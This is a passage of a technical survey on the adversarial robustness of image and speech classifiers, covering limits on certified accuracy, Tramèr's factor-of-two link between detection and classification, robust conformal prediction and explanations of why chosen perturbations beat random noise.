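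Such a model can still score well on test data if it relies on a feature that predicts the label without determining it. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel don't remove this signal. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified task. The correct label is the sign of a number x₁, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the cleaned training data. A classifier that uses only x₂ looks very robust, because no change smaller than 1 alters its output. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the correct label while the classifier's output stays the same.

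Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made models agree with people somewhat more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

Photographs show signs of the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, or 0.098, reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10. This is slightly below the 0.106 that class separation suggests is safe. They also cite defences designed to withstand changes of 32/255 on the same dataset, which are large enough to blend one class into another.

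### Why a better distance is hard to find

A designer might hope to avoid these problems with a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. If x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has another one, then

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The ℓ distances don't have this property. In one of the paper's illustrations, a change with an ℓ2 distance of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A guarantee with a radius large enough to cover the noise would also require the model to call the pineapple a goldfinch. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a similar problem within datasets, where an image can be closer to an example of another class than to one of its own.

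Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, by showing how to turn either one into the other.

1. Given an aligned distance, take one labelled example from each class. Any new input is closer to the example from its own class than to all the others, so the nearest example always gives the right label.
2. Given a perfect classifier f, set dist(x, x') = 0 if f(x) = f(x') and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then always closer together than inputs with different ones.

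The lemma rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut, but a guarantee requires only a perturbation set whose members all share the right answer. The set can leave out many other inputs with that answer, so a small ℓ∞ radius can be useful even though it excludes harmless changes such as a slight rotation of the picture.

### Overlapping classes and the Bayes error

Some inputs don't have a single certain answer even before anyone changes them. A photograph of an animal from behind may show a cat or a dog. If it is a cat with probability 70%, the best a classifier can do is to answer "cat" and be wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs,

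β = E[1 − maxₖ p(k | x)],

where p(k | x) is the probability that input x has label k. No classifier can have an accuracy above 1 − β.

Zhang and Sun show that certified accuracy has a lower ceiling, because a certificate requires the same output at every input within distance ε. They imagine spreading each input's label evenly over its neighbourhood of radius ε. Near a boundary this mixes the labels of different classes, so the Bayes error of the new distribution q is at least as large as the original one. Certified accuracy as researchers normally measure it can then be at most 1 − ζ, where

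ζ = ∫_B q(x) dx + ∫_{outside B} (1 − maxₖ q(k | x)) q(x) dx.

Here B is the set of inputs within ε of a boundary where the most probable label changes. The integral over B accounts for these inputs, and the other integral accounts for errors from uncertain labels elsewhere.

For example, suppose grey values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are too close to the boundary, so the integral over B is 0.2. If 5% of all labels are also wrong at random, the remaining inputs add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Certified accuracy can then be at most 76%, although ordinary accuracy could reach 95%.

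Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which an input with any label uncertainty counts as a failure. This is very demanding, since a picture that 99 out of 100 people call a cat would fail. For K classes, the unavoidable error is at least K/(K − 1) × β, where β is the Bayes error. This is because the most probable label has a probability of at least 1/K, so an uncertain input adds at most 1 − 1/K to the Bayes error. With ten classes and a Bayes error of 5%, at least 5.6% of inputs fail.

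The usual version of the ceiling works well on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution. At ℓ∞ radius 0.15, the ceiling on certified accuracy is 85.72%, and a classifier trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49%. The best earlier result they report is a certified accuracy of 62.84%, from 2023.

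The CIFAR-10 ceiling is much less reliable because nobody knows the true distribution of these images. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every known image. This method is often inaccurate for data with thousands of dimensions.

There is also direct evidence that the 67.49% ceiling is too low. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the ceiling's radius of 2/255. If the ceiling were right, more than 6% of the test images would have to be misclassified under some perturbation within 2/255, even though AutoAttack found none within 8/255. This is possible, because AutoAttack can miss perturbations that work, but it seems unlikely.

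Yang and colleagues cite other estimates that put the unavoidable error on standard datasets at zero for typical radii. Zhang and Sun reply that information is lost when a photograph is taken and compressed, so some uncertainty always remains. They add that human annotators gave more than one label to over a third of the CIFAR-10 images in a relabelling project. Some of that disagreement may be due to careless mistakes. Overlap between classes limits certified accuracy, but nobody has yet established by how much for real photographs.

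### How much of the gap on CIFAR-10 is real

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is still the 73.71% reached by Bartoldson and colleagues. Their model ranks first on RobustBench, just ahead of MeanSparse, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Progress seems to have slowed, since the models in Bunzel's survey of this benchmark all date from 2024 or earlier.

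The model fails on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test images (26.29%). It misclassifies 6.32% of the images even without an attack. To find out how many of the 2,629 failures people could avoid, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones.

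So about 28% of the gap comes from images that no longer clearly show what their label says. They fall into two groups:

- In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the people made the same wrong prediction as the model. A horse may now look like a dog, for instance. The right answer has changed, so ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for these images. They account for about 11% of the gap.
- The other 440 or so are ambiguous and don't clearly show any object. They account for about 17% of the gap. The attack has destroyed the right answer without putting another in its place.

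The remaining 72% of the gap consists of images that people can still recognise but the model cannot. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images the model got right. The estimate is rough because it is based on three people from the research team, who also mislabelled some of the clean originals. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their score further.

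The team reached a similar number by a different route. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. With perfect synthetic data and unlimited N and D, only E = 0.48 remains. They convert loss to accuracy with the fitted line 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 90%. The close match with the human score may be partly luck, since another version of their formula has E = 0.52, or about 87%. It is also a very long extrapolation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best model.

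Invalid images may become more common as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks. This is probably because a robust network ignores changes that are meaningless to people, so an attack has to alter what the picture shows.

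## Rejecting a perturbed input instead of correcting it

A system that can decline to answer has an easier goal than one that must always recover the intended output. It must still answer unperturbed inputs correctly, but for a perturbed input it can either give the intended output or decline. For the altered photograph of Roaccutane, a reply that the model couldn't identify the product would have been safe, though less useful than a warning.

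### Robust risk with rejection

A detector is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means that it rejects the input. Tramèr counts a detector f as robust at distance ε on an input x with label y if it outputs y for x itself and either y or ⊥ for every x' within ε of x. The robust risk with rejection is the share of inputs on which this fails:

Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x') is neither y nor ⊥ for some x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε ].

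The condition on x rules out a detector that rejects everything. Robust accuracy with rejection is one minus this risk.

An error-correcting code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. Tramèr proved that the same factor of two holds between the size of perturbations that a detector can reliably reject and the size that a classifier can reliably classify correctly.

### From a detector to a classifier

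Suppose a detector is robust on x at distance ε. It can be turned into a classifier that is right on every x' within ε/2 of x:

1. Run the detector on the received input x'. If it accepts x', output its label.
2. If it rejects x', search the inputs within ε/2 of x' for any that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

The search always has something to find, because x lies within ε/2 of x' and the detector accepts x. It may find some other accepted input z first, but the triangle inequality gives

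d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector outputs only y or ⊥ within ε of x. Since it accepts z, it must label z as y. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where z is x'.

For example, suppose the original is a grey pixel of either 0.2 (dark) or 0.8 (light). A detector outputs "dark" up to 0.3 and "light" from 0.7, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at ε = 0.4, since a dark pixel can reach at most 0.6. If the classifier receives 0.4, it searches from 0.2 to 0.6. In that range, the detector accepts only values up to 0.3, so the classifier outputs "dark".

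The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's robust risk with rejection at ε. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean inputs, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs it on the received input x' and rejects x' if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of x' a different label. This detector cannot accept an x' that is within ε of x and has the wrong label. The midpoint between x and x' is within ε/2 of both, so it would have to get the wrong label, because the detector accepted x', and also the right one, because the classifier is robust on x.

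Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof relies on a midpoint, an input halfway between two others. A midpoint always exists between two images under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, but not between two texts that are one edit apart.

The converse, building a detector from a robust classifier, lowers clean accuracy. The detector also rejects unperturbed inputs that lie too close to a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A detector built from the CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues would handle perturbations of up to 16/255 but classify at most 73.71% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the model itself.

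Both constructions are computationally inefficient. The first searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts, and the second searches for one with a different label. There are far too many nearby inputs to try one by one, and no known faster method always works for neural networks. In the second construction, a certificate that no nearby input has a different label can replace the search, but the detector then also rejects safe inputs that have no certificate.

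Neither construction needs more training data, because each takes a trained model and changes only how it produces outputs. A detector robust at twice a given distance therefore needs at least as much training data as a classifier robust at that distance.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. A claim of a certain robust accuracy with rejection at ε implies that an inefficient classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at ε/2, and this classifier can be compared with the best ones of the time.

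Some papers reported only separate error rates, so Tramèr added them up. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, wrongly rejected up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks. These rates total at most 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The sum may count the same image twice, so the claimed accuracy could be higher.

These are six of the comparisons:

| Dataset | Detector's limit ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
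|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a better classifier than any then known. The gap was usually wide, though it is only two points in the last row. Later classifiers have not closed the larger gaps. For example, the third row implies 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, and the best current classifier is less accurate than that even against smaller perturbations of 8/255.

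This doesn't prove that the 12 detectors fail. Each paper either contains an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or overstates its detector's robustness. Tramèr considers the second more likely, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and many of the detectors are simple statistical tests. The MNIST claim in the first row is also hard to believe because its limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often substitute that image.

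Tests of earlier detectors support this view. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten and evaded all of them by searching for inputs that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

Even a high detection rate on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection if the attacker can run the detector privately. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) considers a detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. An attacker who prepares 3,000 adversarial inputs can expect about three to pass and can submit only those. The paper proposes drawing a detector at random from a large family for each input, so that the attacker can't test against it beforehand.

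Results for certified models closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a classifier that has 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255 to a detector that has 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the detector 32%. The theorem does not cover patch attacks, which can completely change one connected region of a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

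### What computation might add

The audit is a reason to doubt a claim only if unlimited computing time when classifying an input wouldn't by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr acknowledges that this is an open question but thinks data is scarcer than computing time. Training on attacked images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images.

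Limits on the attacker's computation do help in some tasks. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes one where every input carries a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks the signature with a public key and rejects the input if the check fails. An attacker who alters the input needs a new valid signature, and forging one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The input also contains the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that a small change can't replace it with the attacker's own key.

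Tramèr's theorem gives no robust classifier here because its premise of low robust risk fails. Robust risk counts every wrongly accepted input, including ones nobody could find in practice. Forged inputs exist near the original, and an attacker with unlimited time could find them by trying every signature.

The signed task is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar works for ordinary image classification. Their detector would also reject a photograph if camera noise changed a single pixel after signing, so it protects against tampering but can't tolerate natural perturbations.

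Detecting an attack can be harder than answering correctly when a task has many valid answers. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting adversarial inputs with answering them correctly, for attackers and defenders with limited resources. The two are equivalent for classification. But under cryptographic assumptions, there is one constructed generative task for which a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack. If two answers to the same input differ in classification, at least one is wrong, but in a generative task both may be valid, so disagreement is not a reliable sign of an attack.

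*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that computation done after the input arrives can protect a system where no fixed published model could. In its task, each question is a point in a long calculation, and a valid answer is a point sufficiently far ahead. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the questions require more steps than its training included. Encryption hides how far along a question is, so the model can't recognise questions from late in the calculation. A defender who continues the calculation after receiving the question can still answer. This is evidence that extra computation can help in principle, but the task was designed to demonstrate that benefit.

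A defender may also gain from seeing the test inputs, without their labels, before choosing a model. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combine this with rejection and report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier of the time. The comparison favors their method because it counts rejected attacks as successes for the defense. Tramèr's rule suggests comparing the result with classifiers at 4/255, which had already reached about 79%, though the rule was not proved for this setting.

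### Returning a short list of outputs

A system can return several possible outputs for a doubtful input instead of rejecting it. Conformal prediction chooses this list so that it contains the right label with a chosen probability, called its coverage. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, show that conformal prediction is equivalent to list decoding with lists of varying length, where the true label corresponds to the message and the input to the received string.

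Suppose a designer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled examples that the model did not see in training. The designer records the probability the model gave to the right label of each example, then sets a threshold q so that 90 of the 99 values are at or above it. If q is 0.15 and the model gives a new photograph 60% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the list contains "cat" and "dog". The new example is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 by the probability given to the right label, so its true label has at least a 90% chance of being on the list.

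This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists then have to be long. A list of every label always contains the right one but is useless, so researchers judge the methods by average list length. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for codes, since up to 10% of lists may miss the right label with no sign that they have.

The ranking argument fails for perturbed inputs because they no longer resemble the calibration examples. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that very small adversarial changes reduced the coverage of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to nearly zero. Language models have a similar problem when their input includes wrong answers from peers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that one model changed its answer in 16% of cases and another in 76%, and that calibrating each model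 separately did not restore coverage.

Robust conformal prediction repairs this by lowering the bar for every label. With s(z, k) as the score of label k for input z, the list for a received input x' contains every k for which

max { s(z, k) : d(z, x') ≤ r } ≥ q.

The original x is one of the inputs z, so if the right label was on the list for x, it is also on the list for x'. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or more for every perturbation up to r.

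Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski bound it with random noise. They calibrate the method so that the right label usually passes a test on at least a share p of noisy copies of the input. An ℓ2 change of size r can lower that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this is about 0.40. The method then lists every label that passes on at least 40% of the copies instead of 60%, which makes the list longer.

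How much longer depends heavily on the method. On ImageNet, an earlier method that used 2,000 noisy copies per image could guarantee 90% coverage only by listing all 1,000 classes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained shorter lists from the same number of copies, and on CIFAR-10 they needed only about 150 copies. Their lists were also half as long as those from a method based on network verification, when compared at that method's very small radius of 0.02. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies to one, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, so a perturbed input's list may omit the right label even if the clean input's list included it.

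Natural perturbations raise the same trade-off. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests lists on blurred and foggy images and finds that they grow quickly towards the full set of classes as the designer allows for larger changes. For mild motion blur, one method averaged 90.7% coverage over repeated calibrations, but about a quarter of them fell below 90%.

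### What rejection costs a deployed system

Robust risk with rejection counts every refusal of a perturbed input as a success, even if the change was tiny and harmless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and a person has to take over.

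They also tested an MNIST detector that looks good by the usual measures. It rejects 1.82% of clean digits and has a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.50% at ℓ∞ distance 0.4. However, for 99.30% of test digits, some change of at most 0.02 makes the detector reject the input. Rejection may be the best response at 0.4, where people often read a different digit, but a change of 0.02 leaves the digit legible. An attacker who only wants to stop the service could therefore get almost any input rejected.

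Rejection also affects harmless users. At a rejection rate of 1.82%, a system that receives a million ordinary requests a day would refuse about 18,200 of them, even if nobody attacked it.

Chen and colleagues propose counting a rejection as an error when the perturbation is smaller than a fraction α of ε. With α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and with α = 1 it is ordinary robust risk. For tasks with two labels, they show that if a classifier is robust at 2ε/3, a detector that rejects everything within ε/3 of the classifier's boundary is correct for all perturbations below ε/3 and never gives a wrong label for perturbations up to ε. Handling small perturbations correctly thus requires a classifier robust at 2ε/3, rather than the ε/2 that suffices when rejections never count as errors.

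Lists can be attacked in the same way. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the perturbation producing the longest list of labels, until the list is no longer informative to the user. The coverage guarantee does not prevent this, because adding labels to a list never removes the right one.

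## Why random noise is tolerated and chosen perturbations are not

Image classifiers usually give the same answer when random noise changes every pixel, but a much smaller change chosen by an attacker can make them misclassify the image. Even very simple classifiers behave this way, and for a linear classifier, a short calculation gives how much smaller the attacker's change can be.

### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

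A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, consists of 150,528 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, with d = 150,528.

The classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. Suppose the weight vector w has length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1, and a picture of a cat has a score of 1. The score is then also the picture's margin, its ℓ2 distance from the boundary between the two answers.

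Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every number. The expected squared length of this noise is 150,528 × 0.3² ≈ 13,548, so its length is about 116. It changes the score by w₁n₁ + … + w_d n_d, where nᵢ is the noise in coordinate i. Each term has variance 0.3² × wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up to

0.3² × (w₁² + … + w_d²) = 0.3².

The score therefore moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The answer flips only if the score falls by more than 1, or 3.33 standard deviations, which happens about 4 times in 10,000.

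An attacker who knows the weights can subtract 1.01 × w from the picture. This change has length 1.01 and lowers the score by 1.01 × (w₁² + … + w_d²) = 1.01, so it always flips the answer. If all weights have the same size, each is about 1/388, and each number in the picture changes by only about 0.0026. An image file with 256 levels can't store a change that small, because its levels are about 0.0039 apart, but the attacker could instead move about two-thirds of the values by one level.

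The noise is more than 100 times as long as the chosen change, but it spreads evenly over 150,528 perpendicular directions, and the score depends on only one of them. Random bit flips damage a codeword less than chosen ones for a similar reason. Defences that vote over noisy copies of an input rely on this tolerance of random noise.

### How distinguishable the classes are

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap grows with √d for every linear classifier. They compared ρ_adv, the average length of the smallest change that flips the answer, with the average length at which a random change has a small probability of flipping it. For a probability of 1%, the random length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times ρ_adv. In the example above, these bounds put the ratio between 119 and 414, and its exact value is √d/2.33,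 or 167.

They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, using images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1. Chosen changes flipped its answer at an average length of 0.08, while random changes needed 0.97, about 12 times as much. The formula √784/2.33 also gives 12.

A large ratio doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile, since the margin could be so wide that even the best attack would need a visible change. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also derived a limit on ρ_adv. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier without the constant b, it is

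ρ_adv ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, M is a bound on the length of any input and R is the classifier's error rate. If the averages are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it was trained. This is common for photographs, because pictures of the same thing vary so much that their average shows little.

One of the paper's examples uses square pictures that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is slightly brighter in the pictures with vertical lines and slightly darker in the others. If the pictures are 5 × 5 pixels and the shift is 0.02 up or down, a linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the brightness of all 25 pixels. But an attacker who darkens each pixel by just over 0.02, a change of length 0.1, makes the classifier label a vertical line as horizontal.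 Replacing the vertical line with a horizontal one takes a change of length 2.8.

A classifier that multiplies pixels can detect the direction of the line instead. For pictures of 2 × 2 pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, the score

(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

is positive for vertical lines and negative for horizontal ones, whatever the shift in brightness. Flipping it takes a change of length 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier when the shift is 0.05. More flexible classifiers were also more robust on the handwritten digits. The best one had a ρ_adv of 0.32, four times that of the linear classifier, though still less than half the average distance of 0.72 to the nearest digit of the other class.

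Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fragile because they aren't flexible enough for the task. This is convincing for linear classifiers but not for modern networks, which can withstand attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image and still fail on new ones.

### The compression account

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) attributes fragility to the information that a classifier discards. The paper treats every clean input as a codeword that depends on its label and on many details irrelevant to the label. In speech recognition, the label is the sentence, and the details include the speaker's pitch, accent and mood. Each label therefore has many codewords. The paper assumes that codewords with different labels are at least some minimum distance apart.

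The classifier first reduces the N numbers of an input y to a summary h(y) of M numbers, with M much smaller than N. It then chooses a label from the summary alone. Inputs with the same summary get the same label, no matter how different they are, so an attacker doesn't have to turn x into an input t of another class. Matching the summary of t is enough. The smallest change that does this is the effective distance between x and t,

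d_h(x, t) = min { ‖w‖ : h(x + w) = h(t) }.

The effective distance can't exceed the ordinary distance, because the change w = t − x always turns x into t. But it can be much smaller. In the 5 × 5 line pictures, the ordinary distance between a vertical and a horizontal line is 2.8, but their effective distance is 0.2 if the summary is the total brightness.

The main theorem, which Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, prove in full, makes two assumptions:

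- The summary is linear, h(y) = Ay, and the entries of the matrix A are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
- The classifier outputs label i exactly when the summary of y equals the summary of some input within distance r of cᵢ, the codeword with label i that is closest to x.

The cheapest way to match the summary of t is to project t − x onto the M directions that A responds to. A random projection of this kind shrinks a vector by a factor of about √(M/N). When M is large, an attacker can therefore very probably reach label i with a change of length at most about

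√(M/N) × ‖cᵢ − x‖ − r.

If x is itself a codeword, random noise very probably leaves its label unchanged up to a length of about √(N/M) × r.

For example, suppose the classifier reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, so √(M/N) is 1/10. If the nearest codeword with another label is 50 away and r is 2, a chosen change of length 3 is enough to change the label, while the classifier withstands random noise of length 20. A decoder that compares the whole input with every codeword and picks the nearest withstands any change shorter than 25, because the input stays closer to its original codeword than to any codeword with another label.

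For summaries that aren't linear, Yi and colleagues prove a weaker result. If h is differentiable at x, the largest effect that a very small change can have on the summary is at least √(N/M) times the average effect of a random change of the same length. For a digit classifier that turns 784 pixels into 10 numbers, this factor is about 9. For the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and a single score, it is 388. The result covers only very small changes and their effect on the summary, so it doesn't establish how large a change must be to alter the label.

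Compression does not always cause fragility. Xie and colleagues call the fragility unavoidable, but the theorem depends on A being random. With only two codewords, the nearest-codeword decoder needs just one number, the input's position along the line between them. This summary discards 9,999 of the 10,000 dimensions but preserves the full distance of 50, so it does not reduce robustness. Ten labels with one codeword each would need at most nine numbers. Compression reduces robustness when it loses the differences between labels. That may often happen in practice, since real labels have countless codewords and a short summary is unlikely to preserve all the distances between them.

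High dimension is enough to explain why chosen changes do more damage than random ones of the same size, even without compression. If two codewords are 50 apart in 10,000 dimensions, a chosen change just over 25 long makes the nearest-codeword decoder fail, but random noise has to be about 1,070 long to make it fail even 1% of the time. Compression can explain why the successful changes are so small compared with the distance between classes.

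Xie and colleagues also tested DeepSpeech, a speech recognition system. A program read out ten sentences from a Dickens novel, and the team recorded them in a quiet room. They then altered each recording so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as "he travels the fastest who travels alone". The alterations had about a fifth of the energy of the room noise already in the recordings.

To detect the attack, the team fed each transcript back into the reading program and compared the resulting sound with the recording. The match was poor for all ten altered recordings, so the test caught every attack, but it was also poor for some unaltered recordings that DeepSpeech had transcribed with mistakes. The test was easy because the same synthetic voice produced both sounds, which removed the variation between speakers, and because the attack wasn't designed to evade the check.

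### A robust classifier that cannot be learned

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it in reasonable time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs a task where this provably happens under a standard cryptographic assumption.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns a string x into a single bit with the help of a secret key k. Anyone who has the key can compute the bit easily. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing many of them. An input of the task is built like this:

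1. Draw a random string x, such as 110, and compute F_k(x). Suppose the result is 0.
2. For label 0, add this bit to the end of x, which gives 1100. For label 1, add the opposite bit, which gives 1101.
3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code. In the Hamming (7,4) code, 1100 becomes 0111100 and 1101 becomes 1010101.
4. Put the label in front. The finished inputs are 0 0111100 for label 0 and 1 1010101 for label 1.

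The actual construction uses much longer strings and a code of length m that corrects up to m/8 errors.

A learner quickly learns that the first bit is the label, and a classifier that reads only this bit is right on every clean input. An attacker can defeat it by always setting the first bit to 0, which changes at most one bit. Someone who has the key can ignore the first bit, correct any errors in the rest, and check whether the last data bit equals F_k(x). These steps give a fast classifier that withstands up to m/8 changed bits. A learner without the key has to predict F_k for a string it hasn't seen, so it can do no better than guess.

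The obstacle here is computing time, not a lack of data. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 150 examples would almost certainly identify a 128-bit key. But the only general method is to try the keys one by one, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Replacing F_k with a function that nobody can compute efficiently leaves the task with no efficient robust classifier, although a slow one still exists.

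The task is very artificial. Its designers planted the label in the first bit and hid all other information about the label behind a secret key, whereas people can recognise a cat in a photograph without a key. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, can be used to build one-way functions. Some such tasks would give a weak form of public-key encryption. The researchers would be very surprised if image classification did this, and they suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently with algorithms that nobody has found yet.

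That hope depends on a strict definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attacker reduces every efficient learner to guessing. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this definition because the best model still classifies about 74% of the attacked images correctly. Computational limits could keep learners at 74% on a natural task without making the task useful for cryptography, and the converse would not apply.

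Computational hardness also doesn't always produce a gap between random and chosen changes. In another of the paper's tasks, one class consists of the codewords of a random code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Clean inputs are easy to classify with basic algebra. But if 0.1√m of the m bits flip at random (10 out of 10,000, for example), no efficiently learned classifier can beat guessing, assuming a well-studied decoding problem is hard. A robust classifier exists too, but it needs secret information about the code.

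### Testing the rival explanations

Researchers still don't agree on why trained networks are fragile, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Besides computation, the main proposed explanations are a shortage of data, the geometry of the regions that networks assign to each class, and the way networks compress information.

A shortage of data can cause fragility in constructed tasks. Degwekar and colleagues cite one, telling apart two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, where learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. They also cite a proof that the number of examples never has to grow by more than a factor proportional to the dimension. That limit still allows a serious shortage, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, and a factor of 3,072 would mean about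 150 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more synthetic images reduce the loss under attack, which fits this explanation. But a lack of examples can't explain why a classifier is fragile on the images it has already seen, and Fawzi and colleagues measured the fragility of their digit classifiers on the training images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a geometric explanation. They started from images of pure noise and altered each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 90%. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the resulting images vary as

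(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances along the D principal directions. The result is D if the images vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given picture, so a small change can move the picture into it. The explanation predicts that networks with lower-dimensional regions are more robust, and this held across 18 networks.

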